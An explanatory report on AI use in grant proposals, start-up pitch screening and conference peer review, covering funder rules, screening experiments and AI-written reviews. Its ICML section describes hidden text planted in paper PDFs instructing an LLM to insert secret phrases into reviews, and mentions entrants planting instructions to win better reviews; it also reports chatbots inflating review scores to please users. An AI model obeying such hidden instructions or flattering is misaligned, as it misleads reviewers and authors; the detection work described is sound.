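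The fall in success rates is much clearer. The chance of winning a Marie Curie fellowship dropped from 16.4% to 9.6% in 2025, and some bids that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. With about 1,600 awards expected from the 2026 call, the rate will be around 7%. If grant panels, like the NeurIPS committees, agree least when they are most selective, more applications for the same money will make the results more arbitrary, whether or not AI wrote any of the applications.

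### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Application counts can't show how many researchers use LLMs or whether doing so helps them. The best evidence comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of proposals and awards at NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science. Two large research universities gave Qian and colleagues every proposal they had submitted with a requested start date between 2021 and 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. These proposals are confidential and include rejected ones, which researchers can rarely study. Qian and colleagues added the public record of every award from the same years, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH. They analysed only the abstracts.

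They did not need to decide whether AI had written any particular abstract. Using a method developed by Liang and colleagues, they estimated α, the fraction of sentences that an LLM had modified. For each agency they took 6,000 abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand the points into a new abstract. Then they counted how often each word appeared in the two sets. If a share p of human sentences contain a given word, and a share q of LLM sentences do, then the share of sentences containing it in a mixed collection should be

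(1 − α) × p + α × q.

Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 10 of every 1,000 LLM sentences. If it appears in 2.8 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's abstracts, then α, the share of LLM sentences, is 0.2. The full method uses every word in the shared vocabulary. It calculates how probable each sentence would be as human text and as LLM text, then finds the value of α that makes the whole collection most likely. At NIH, the strongest signs of LLM text included "delve", "crucial", "intricate" and "pivotal", while "develop", "increase" and "work" were signs of human text.

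This method works far better on a large collection than on one text. In the hypothetical example, "pivotal" would appear about 28 times in 10,000 sentences, compared with 10 if nobody had used an LLM, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. In a ten-sentence abstract, the word would probably not appear at all, and if it did, a person might well have chosen it. A funder could therefore estimate fairly accurately how much LLM text it receives without being able to identify any applicant who used an LLM.

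The pooled estimate counts any drift towards LLM vocabulary as LLM use, although people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its words. It also depends on the reference model, GPT-3.5, which most researchers were not using in 2025. The broad result is still convincing, because estimated use was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 in all four sets of abstracts. NIH's average stayed below NSF's.

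Qian and colleagues also estimated α for each abstract separately. The scores formed two clusters, one near zero and another around 10–15%, which suggests that some investigators largely avoid LLMs while others use them for a noticeable part of the text. Individual scores are much noisier than the pooled ones. This noise would be a bigger problem if a funder used a single score to accuse an applicant than it is in a statistical analysis of thousands of abstracts, where random errors tend to weaken a real association.

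### Distinctiveness and success

To measure how unusual a project was, Qian and colleagues used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its content. They calculated each abstract's average distance from all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked each year's abstracts by that distance from 0 to 100. A low rank means the project closely resembles those the agency funded the previous year.

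They then related each outcome to α, controlling for the year, the field, the amount of money and the investigator. Controlling for the investigator means comparing each person's proposals with one another, so the result isn't distorted if better researchers happen to use LLMs more. The table compares abstracts at the 25th percentile of estimated LLM use with those at the 75th.

| Outcome with higher LLM use | NSF | NIH |
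|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of awards | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications from an award so far | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited publications so far | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Distinctiveness was also lower in the confidential proposals, so the agencies' funding choices don't fully explain the pattern. Qian and colleagues tested whether LLMs could make different projects look similar by making all prose sound alike. They measured the 2021 abstracts again after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them. The abstracts' average distance from earlier grants hardly changed, so the measure seems to respond to content more than to wording.

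The result is also less secure because it depends partly on which model's text is used to define "LLM use". When Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini as the reference model instead of GPT-3.5, they found no significant link between LLM use and distinctiveness. They suggest that GPT-3.5 better matches what researchers were using in 2023, which may be right.

The funding advantage at NIH appears only when investigators are compared with themselves. Without that control, the estimate is about a third of the size and indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that investigators who are generally less successful use LLMs more, which would hide the benefit when different people are compared.

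The estimated effect at NSF is close to zero, but the sample is small (1,600 proposals), and the 95% range runs from about −0.16 to +0.21 for each unit of α. That range includes NIH's estimate of 0.19, so the results don't establish that the two agencies differ. Qian and colleagues describe the effect as dependent on the agency, and speculate that NIH reviewers might favour safe projects that are sure to produce papers. A simpler possibility is that NSF has a similar effect, but the sample was too small to reveal it.

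All of these results are correlations. An investigator may use an LLM for a routine follow-up proposal and write a more daring one by hand. The type of project would then explain both the LLM use and the low distinctiveness. Routine follow-ups may also be easier to get funded. Comparing proposals by the same investigator can't remove this problem, because the choice varies from one proposal to the next. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore overstates the study's findings.

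Even if the advantage at NIH is real and LLMs cause it, the advantage would disappear once all applicants used LLMs, because a fixed budget pays for a limited number of grants. Proposals would still be less distinctive, which would matter more to agencies that want to support unconventional research.

### What applicants may do

NIH has the strictest rule of the large funders discussed here. Its notice NOT-OD-25-132 applies to applications due from 25 September 2025. NIH will not consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI", or that contain any section that is, and does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the government's Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct. It can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

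The same notice limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH can enforce this easily by counting applications. The limit prevents one investigator from submitting 40 proposals, but it doesn't address growth in the number of people who each submit one. The ERC's 2027 rules already allow only one submission per investigator across the year's main calls, according to the University of Zurich's *ERC WP 2027 Changes to eligibility rules*, so the 7,710 Starting Grant proposals came from about as many people. The ERC had also planned tighter limits on resubmission, but after a backlash from researchers it kept them only for Synergy Grants.

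The notice leaves "substantially" undefined. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows applicants to use AI "in limited aspects to reduce administrative burden". In a May reminder, NIH (2026) went further and told researchers they could use AI to edit or polish text where their institution, journal or funder allows it. It advised them to describe any AI use in the application and to check every reference. It also listed what might count as misconduct, including invented references or AI-generated data presented as real, and wholly AI-generated applications that may contain false or copied information. NIH said it did not plan to raise concerns about responsible use. Applicants can now be fairly confident about using AI to polish text, but they still can't tell how much AI drafting is too much.

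NSF encourages but does not require applicants to disclose how they used generative AI, and it holds them responsible for the accuracy and originality of what they submit. Because applicants face no penalty for not disclosing permitted use, the disclosures will probably understate how common AI use is.

The Research Funders Policy Group, a group of British funders, added examples of acceptable AI use to its joint statement in June 2026. Applicants may use AI for translation, hypotheses and abstracts, and to improve their English, cut the word count, compare literature, analyse data and write code. They must not fake references, misrepresent their qualifications, or generate all or part of an application "without human involvement". The statement describes acknowledging AI output as best practice, but individual funders can require it.

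The British and NIH rules conflict most over ideas and drafting. NIH objects to AI-developed applications because it wants the applicants' own ideas, while the British funders explicitly allow AI to help generate ideas. An abstract that an LLM drafts and the applicant corrects is acceptable to the British funders, but NIH might treat it as a section substantially developed by AI. A team applying to both would have to follow the stricter rules or write two versions.

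Charitable funders don't have a common position either. The British Heart Foundation, Cancer Research UK and the Association of Medical Research Charities all signed the joint statement with the state funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), so British medical charities largely ask the same of applicants as UKRI does. NLnet's near-total ban is closer to NIH's approach, but stricter about using AI to polish text.

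### Whether anyone enforces the rules

No funder seems to have publicly identified an application it rejected, or a grant it cancelled, for breaking a rule on AI-written text. In a May 2026 reminder, NIH said it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI and research integrity, but gave no number of cases or penalties. Funders usually keep rejected applications confidential, so NIH may have rejected some for breaking its rule without the public knowing.

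NIH says it uses the latest technology to detect AI-generated applications, but it doesn't name the software or the threshold for flagging one. Rees considers bans unenforceable and says that attempts to detect AI produce "a huge number of false positives". That claim is out of date for text that a person wrote unaided, but detectors do often flag text that a person wrote and AI polished, which NIH permits. The agency would need drafts or an interview to find out whether a flagged applicant had broken its rule.

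Universities do some of the enforcement. The University of California, San Francisco has investigators certify that an application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Like the literary prizes' declarations, the certification depends on applicants being honest.

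Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the research team and its record. UKRI has moved a little in that direction. Since October 2026, its plans have included interviews to verify some higher-risk awards, in which applicants have to explain the research themselves. Interviewing every applicant would be far more expensive, and funders are already struggling with the number of applicants.

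## How do start-up competitions and investors handle AI-written pitches and AI screening?

Investors usually meet founders before giving them money, so an AI-written pitch can win a founder a meeting but rarely an investment. AI matters more during initial screening, when investors and competitions pick a few founders from hundreds or thousands of applicants. Founders now use AI to get through screening, and some competitions use it to screen applicants.

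### What investors say about AI-written pitches

In a May 2026 post, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), Paul Graham, co-founder of the accelerator Y Combinator, complained that many founders' emails are now written in a "hard-hitting journalistic style" that no founder used before. Graham says he has "never knowingly finished reading" an email that AI wrote and a person signed. Such emails make him feel lied to, and he concludes that the founder can't write well alone. He doesn't object to all uses of AI, according to The Decoder's report on the post.

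*VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) describes founders' use of AI in emails and pitch decks as venture capitalists' latest screening test. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why founders should never use AI-generated pitch decks*, a venture capitalist who looks through between a dozen and a hundred decks a week writes that the AI-made ones all have the same slides and mannerisms. The writer is happy for founders to use AI for research or polish, but not to do their thinking.

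This evidence is all anecdotal. Graham can count only the AI-written emails he recognised, and he may have liked others without knowing. The venture capitalist says investors flip through a deck in 20 seconds and turn down 99 in 100, so they would reject nearly all AI-made decks even if they couldn't tell that AI had made them.

There seems to be no rigorous experiment in which investors rate matched human and AI pitches without knowing which is which. Such a test would show whether AI pitches are worse or whether investors mainly dislike what the use of AI suggests about the founder. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on creative writing described earlier, in which readers rated work about 6% lower when they believed AI was involved. Graham reacts much more harshly by not reading any further, but nobody knows how many investors do the same.

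### What accelerators ask for besides text

Several accelerators rely on evidence that is harder to produce with a chatbot. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz runs one called speedrun, which invests up to $1 million in each company. According to its *FAQ*, a person reads every application, and the team spends most of that time on the section about the founders. The team may then ask for a short video, a 15-minute interview or both. Founders must speak in the video themselves, without using an AI-generated voice.

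Speedrun would need a lot of time to keep its promise to read every application. It takes 70 to 80 companies at a time and accepts fewer than 0.4% of applicants, which implies at least 17,500 applications for each intake. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 1,460 hours, or 36 hours for each of its roughly 40 team members. That is feasible, but five minutes leaves little time to notice what is unusual about a company.

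Techstars (2026) also says that its staff personally review every application before the interviews, but it helps founders use AI to apply. In a workshop in May, two of its managing directors explained how they assess each answer and said that 80% of founders get the first question wrong. Techstars then offered applicants a custom version of ChatGPT that suggests improvements to a draft application. Once most applicants use it, a good answer to the first question will be weaker evidence that a founder understands the problem. The directors put far more weight on the team, and one of them also looks for results from what the founders have already built.

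Y Combinator has started to assess how well founders use AI. In 2026 it added an experimental question asking applicants to attach their most impressive session with an AI coding agent, according to one applicant, vmysla, in *Closing the Loop*. Applicants to its Startup School Taipei can also attach scores from Paxel, a Y Combinator tool. Paxel sends excerpts from a founder's coding sessions to Claude or GPT, which summarise and score them, and the scores go to Y Combinator. This is process evidence, like the drafts that the Caine Prize examined to find out whether a writer had worked without AI, but Y Combinator uses it to judge whether a founder can direct AI.

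Y Combinator's *YC Interview Guide* warns founders to prepare for unexpected questions and possibly a request for a working demo. Unexpected questions are a good test of whether founders understand their own pitch. A demo proves less than it used to, because AI coding tools have made demos easier to build too. One Techstars director asks whether somebody could build the same product with such tools in a few days or weeks. Evidence from customers is harder to fake, and speedrun accepts returning users or a company that has agreed to help develop the product as evidence, though it doesn't require either. None of these accelerators seems to have published evidence that the changes help it choose better companies.

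### GPT-4's advice at MIT Solve

The best experiment on AI screening took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly challenges for social entrepreneurs with up to $1 million in funding. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community screeners judge 48 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The experts were Solve's staff, sponsors and reviewers. Both groups decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round, using both objective criteria, which they could check against facts, and subjective ones.

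Lane and colleagues randomly varied whether screeners received no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, or the recommendation with its reasons. With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 gave reasons, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but there was no significant difference on objective criteria. The AI help influenced experts and non-experts in much the same way.

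Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presents the extra rejections as a sign that AI can make evaluation more rigorous. That would be true only if the rejected entries deserved to fail, which the experiment couldn't check because it had no correct answers. It does show that reasons are most persuasive where screeners have the fewest facts to test them with. GPT-4's reasons are not a record of how it reached its verdict. It generates both in the same way, so it can give fluent reasons for a bad verdict.

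Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially when the recommendation came with reasons. These screeners may have spotted weak recommendations by reading more closely, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support.

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its real selection process. The tool estimated each entry's chance of passing the first screening and sorted entries into "pass", "fail" and "to review", and staff decided on the last group. *Did AI Get It Right?*, published by MIT Solve, reports that staff rejected 59% to 73% of the "to review" entries, depending on the challenge. Only 3% of that group reached the semi-final.

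Solve also had people check 80 entries that the tool had passed or failed by itself, and they agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an entry that people would have failed. These errors take up later judges' time but don't harm the entrant. In the other two, the tool had failed an entry that people would have passed. On a second look, reviewers decided that the tool had been right about one, and that the other would not have reached the semi-final anyway. This is encouraging, but Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 entries the tool had failed, so readers can't calculate how often it wrongly rejects entries.

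The tool's reasons were much worse than its decisions. For 53% of the entries that both the tool and people failed, people thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. The most common mistakes were about how well an idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology. People judged 63% of the tool's longer written explanations good enough to send to applicants, and Solve decided not to rely on them for feedback yet. The experiment used an earlier system, but the two results together suggest that organisers should be careful about showing judges an AI's reasons, because these can change people's decisions and are often wrong even when the AI's decision is right.

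### ClimaTech's AI judge

The ClimaTech Great Global Innovation Challenge counted AI scores towards its results (Turliuk, Sevilla and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Selection of Climate Tech Startups with AI*). GPT-4o scored 57 applications, and the organisers passed the top 36 to human judges, who didn't know the AI's scores. Human scores made up 75% of the semi-final score and AI scores 25%. In the final, five people and one AI judge scored the four remaining teams, so the AI contributed a sixth of the total. The AI judge also asked questions in the likeness and voice of Tod Hynes, one of the organisers. Some people praised its inclusion, and others found it "creepy".

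The AI's official weight is a poor measure of its influence. In the semi-final, its scores varied less than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 compared with 0.6. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.10 for the AI and 0.45 for the people, so the AI accounted for about 18% of the differences between teams' scores, rather than 25%. The organisers also calculated scores adjusted for each judge's average and spread, which corrects this. In the final, the human scores alone ranked the four teams in the same order. The AI had its largest effect at the start, when it eliminated 21 teams that no human judge then saw.

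The human and AI rankings of the 36 semi-finalists had a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. This is hard to interpret because the AI read the application forms, while the human judges saw the slide decks. One team ranked in the AI's top five and the judges' bottom five, apparently because it had left important information out of its deck. Excluding the AI's 21 lowest-scoring teams may also have reduced the correlation.

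Turliuk and colleagues point out that all four finalists were among the nine teams that the AI had originally scored highest. But the AI's scores helped to choose the finalists, so the overlap is partly circular. The AI's judgments also weren't always consistent. In the final, one AI role scored startup B above startup A, while another, given the same input, put A ahead.

### How much work AI saves

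Savings from AI screening can be smaller than they first appear. In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025) studied 74,436 ideas from 153 contests that a platform ran for major advertisers. They trained a statistical model on experts' ratings and the advertisers' final choices, added an LLM's output, and found that the platform could have reached its shortlists with 28.4% less evaluation effort.

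They attribute only 3.8% of that reduction to the LLM. Read literally, that is about one percentage point of the 28.4, but if they mean 3.8 percentage points, it is about an eighth of the reduction. Either way, most of the reduction came from giving more weight to the experts whose scores best matched the advertisers' preferences, which an organiser with good records could do without an LLM. The LLM looks more useful for replacing experts. With it, the platform could have done without five of ten, compared with three using the statistical model alone. But the experts whose scores it could best reproduce were not necessarily the worst, so replacing them could mean losing good judges.

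*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes an AI system at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager. The system reads pitch decks, searches the web and the company register, and writes a report with scores. In a trial with 20 applications, analysts took an average of 44.7 minutes without the system and 18.9 minutes with it, half of which they spent checking and correcting the report. Sources fully supported 84% of the claims that cited them, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Tang and Carson did not compare the quality of the final assessments made with and without the system.

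### Whether AI scores predict success

Agreement with human screeners is a limited goal, because the screeners may be wrong about which companies will do well. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested prediction directly, using 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The researchers collected every forecast while the projects were still live and registered them publicly before anyone knew the results.

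GPT-5 condensed each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. Each LLM then compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and picked the one it expected to raise more. The researchers gave the same summaries to 346 managers, who each compared three pairs, and pooled the managers' choices into one ranking. Three students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital, each ranked all 30 projects on camera and without AI.

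| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best LLM | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three experts | 0.04 | 52% | Below 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last measure divides the total raised by a forecaster's five favourites by the total raised by the five most successful projects. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's money, so any list that missed it could capture at most 59%. The managers could rank the projects poorly overall and still pick well because they mostly confused mediocre projects with one another, which would not matter to an investor looking for one big winner.

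The best LLMs clearly beat the pooled managers at ranking. The evidence that they beat experts is weaker, because there were only three experts, none of them a leading investor, and Gemini's advantage over the best one falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). A second test, on 26 projects and with LLMs only, produced slightly lower correlations, but the strongest models from the first test were still among the best. The choice of model also matters, since Claude models ranked near the bottom of the LLMs in the first test despite doing well on most other benchmarks.

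Averaging the best expert's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. An organiser that combines human and AI scores, as ClimaTech did, therefore can't assume that the combined score will predict better than the more accurate of the two.

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine LLMs could predict which of 9,000 founders would succeed from their anonymised education and work histories. Success meant that the founder's company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that. GPT-4o had the best overall score. Of the founders it picked, 29% had succeeded, compared with 9% of the whole dataset, but it found only 16% of the successes. DeepSeek-V3's picks were more accurate, at 59%, but it found only 3% of the successes.

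Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs can outperform expert investors, because GPT-4o's picks succeeded at 3.2 times the base rate, while top venture capital firms' picks succeed at 2.9 times their own base rate. In reality, only about 1.9% of start-ups succeed by the study's definition. If GPT-4o kept the same error rates at that base rate, about 7% of its picks would succeed, still slightly above the top firms' 5.6%.

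However, the investors never judged these 9,000 profiles. A company also counts as a failure in the dataset only if it had no sale, public offering or substantial further funding within eight years. Companies that did moderately well fit neither definition, and leaving them out makes the choice easier than the one investors face.

### When the model may already know the outcome

Another problem with tests on past companies is that an LLM may have read what happened to them. Chen and colleagues measured how often models could identify 300 successful founders from their profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% of the founders from the original profiles and 15% from anonymised versions. A model without web access identified about 1% from the anonymised versions. The Kickstarter tournament avoided this problem because the outcomes did not exist yet.

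The DealsFlow study shows how hard it is to remove this kind of leakage from an ordinary backtest. Tang and Carson ran their system on the original pitch decks of companies that the fund had backed. They focused on 142 investments at least three years old, because none of the 73 made in the last two years had yet failed. With those included, ranking companies by year of investment alone would place a surviving company above a failed one 72% of the time. On the older investments, the system ranked the surviving company higher 71% of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.45 with the companies' eventual returns.

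Those results look useful, but information from after the investment could have reached the system in three ways. Its web searches returned current pages, the company register showed whether a firm had since dissolved, and the LLM's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. The system also gives companies credit for claims that outside sources confirm. For companies that more than doubled in value, it found such support in 64% of the factual categories it checked, compared with 38% for companies that failed. The successful companies may have had more evidence behind them from the start, or their success may have brought press coverage later. The study can't separate these explanations, and Tang and Carson don't claim the system can screen new applications better than analysts.

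Even a backtest without leakage would leave out the companies that the fund rejected, so it could show whether the system ranks funded companies well but not how many good applicants it would turn away. The fund may therefore be giving the AI too much authority. DealsFlow can reject an application automatically but can't approve one, so people review the approvals, while a wrongful rejection may never be noticed.

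### Raising money and deserving a prize

In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) had LLMs grade 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* on eight factors, such as market size and the founder's experience. A classifier trained on those grades predicted with 85% accuracy whether the investors made a deal. That figure measures how well AI can predict investors' choices, which may reflect their prejudices, rather than whether the companies later succeeded. The LLMs may also have known some of the outcomes already, because the deals were broadcast.

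Investors can reasonably select for future returns, but a prize may reward something that the market doesn't. An entry to Solve's health equity challenge could deserve to win because it helps patients who can't pay, which might make it a poor investment. ClimaTech required two early-stage and two late-stage finalists, with at least one from the global south, and a fundraising forecast doesn't reflect such aims. VCBench's profiles include the ranking of each founder's university, which may help predict who will build a $500 million company, but a contest that used it to score ideas would penalise founders for where they studied.

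When a prize is for the best idea, there may be no later outcome to check ratings against, which leaves expert judgment as the only available standard. *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) used that standard in climate change contests, comparing ratings from an LLM and from crowds with those of expert juries. The crowds did worse in more specialised contests, while the LLM's performance did not depend on specialisation.

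## How much judging is already done by AI, openly or not?

Some organisers announce that an AI will help to judge, as ClimaTech did when it counted GPT-4o's scores towards its results. Some human judges use an LLM for part of the work and say so. Others paste an entry into a chatbot and submit the answer as their own opinion. Nobody knows how common this is on prize juries and grant panels, which rarely publish what their judges write. Most of the evidence comes from AI conferences.

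### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026 received 75,800 reviews. Pangram ran all the reviews through its EditLens model, which estimates the extent of AI writing or editing in a text, and sorted them into five levels from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. According to Baumann and colleagues, at least 8,015 papers had both a fully AI-generated review and one with some human input.

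Pangram sells detectors, so it has an interest in finding a lot of AI text. But it ran its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as a control, and reported that it never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. Even a false positive rate of 0.5% would account for only about 300 of the 15,899 reviews it flagged as fully AI-generated. The claim that more than half of the reviews involved AI is less certain, because it includes AI-edited reviews, and detectors are much worse at classifying text that mixes human and AI writing.

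ICLR let reviewers use LLMs, so the 21% doesn't measure cheating. The conference held reviewers responsible for the result, and a review with false claims or invented references could get the reviewer's own papers rejected, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. The use was hidden in that the reviews carried no label.

The fully AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.4 compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributes the gap to chatbots' tendency to please their users. But reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may also be more lenient, or may have had better papers to review, so the gap doesn't show how much an AI reviewer adds to a given paper's score.

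There are hardly any figures on how many judges disclose their use of AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in Nature that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. Those breaking a rule have a reason not to disclose it.

### How ICML caught reviewers who had promised not to use AI

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how the conference set out to enforce a ban on LLMs in reviewing. The organisers asked reviewers which of two policies they preferred. Policy A banned LLMs altogether, while Policy B allowed them for understanding the paper and related work and for polishing the review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said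 that either would do.

The organisers then added hidden text to the PDF of every paper, invisible to a human reader, telling an LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

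The hidden text caught 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1% of all the reviews ICML received. A person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only pointing it out. The organisers deleted all 795. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with the rest of their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews were flagged.

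ICML gave the heaviest penalty to the 398 "reciprocal reviewers" among those caught, who had been designated to review in connection with a paper of their own. It rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. Many of those papers probably had co-authors who had broken no rule.

### Why the error rate can be calculated

An organiser can only estimate an ordinary detector's false positive rate, by testing it on a sample of human texts. ICML could calculate its rate because the organisers had drawn the phrases themselves. The draw had nothing to do with a reviewer's style, subject or first language. Suppose a human-written review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both of the secret phrases for that paper are among them is roughly

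(10 ÷ 170,000)² = 1 in 289 million.

Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review across ICML's whole set at 1 in 10,000. This is a far stronger guarantee than Pangram's similar false positive rate on ordinary English prose, which applies to each text.

The calculation works only if the phrases are unpredictable and vary from paper to paper. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, and that the known phrases included "The claims of the paper". One reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If NeurIPS relied on such ordinary phrases, it could not rule out coincidence in the same way. Its organisers say they can't discuss the details without making the method less effective.

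### What the method misses

Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to avoid, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the chatbot's answer. The LLM could also fail to follow the instruction, although most models the organisers tried followed it more than 80% of the time. The method mainly catches people who upload the PDF and copy the result, so the 1% is a minimum. It is also a share of all reviews, including those by Policy B reviewers, against whom ICML took no action.

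A reviewer who has a second LLM paraphrase an AI-written review may still be detected. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), on which ICML based its method, Rao, Kumar and colleagues found that more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after paraphrasing. When they tested the technique on NSF proposals, up to 89% of the AI-written reviews carried the mark, so a research funder could use it to check its own reviewers.

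It is also hard to tell from a flag how the reviewer worked. Someone who read the paper closely and then asked an LLM to write up the verdict would look the same as someone who never opened it. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the flagged reviewers broke a policy they had accepted, and that they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Reviewers as suspects

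Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that nobody builds a healthy reviewing culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects". The Transmitter also reports that the hidden text misled him. Auer converts some PDFs to Word files, which exposed the text, and he at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to get a better review, as some entrants do. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but some reviewers may never have asked.

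Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replies that the method is feasible and that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-written reviews. That support doesn't fully answer Auer, since a popular trap can still damage trust. The better defence of ICML is that its reviewers had agreed to work without LLMs when another policy was on offer, and authors were relying on that agreement. The risk to innocent authors is easier to fix, because an organiser can tell all reviewers beforehand that its papers contain hidden text, though this would help some of them avoid the trap.

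### The AAAI pilot

AAAI used AI reviewers openly for its 2026 conference, after initial submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under $1 each, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

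Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest leads were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising points that respondents had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, judging that they focused more on minor issues, contained more technical errors and made slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

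Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would struggle to catch, and about 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that it judged novelty and significance poorly. In a separate test, the system reviewed papers with 783 planted errors and caught 64% of them overall, but only 45% of those concerning significance.

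The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were by AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings. Authors gave 2,500 responses about human reviews but only 575 about AI ones, and those who rated the AI reviews may not be typical. The AI reviews didn't include a score, but 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

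People can find AI reviews useful without wanting them to be official. In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future. Baumann and colleagues cite another survey, in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. That year, ICLR tried an AI tool that only commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received its comments revised their reviews.

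### Research funders' trials

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) notes that at least one funder already uses LLMs to reduce the burden on reviewers. A less contentious use is choosing reviewers. RoRI's *GRAIL*, a project with funders including the Swiss and Austrian national science funds, has published three case studies of AI matching applications with reviewers.

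UKRI has gone furthest in planning public tests of AI assessment. In July 2026 it promised to cut the median time for deciding on researchers' own proposals from 195 days to 90, and to explore using AI throughout the funding process, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September, UKRI announced a retrospective trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose money through this trial, but it can show only whether AI agrees with past panels, not whether either was right.

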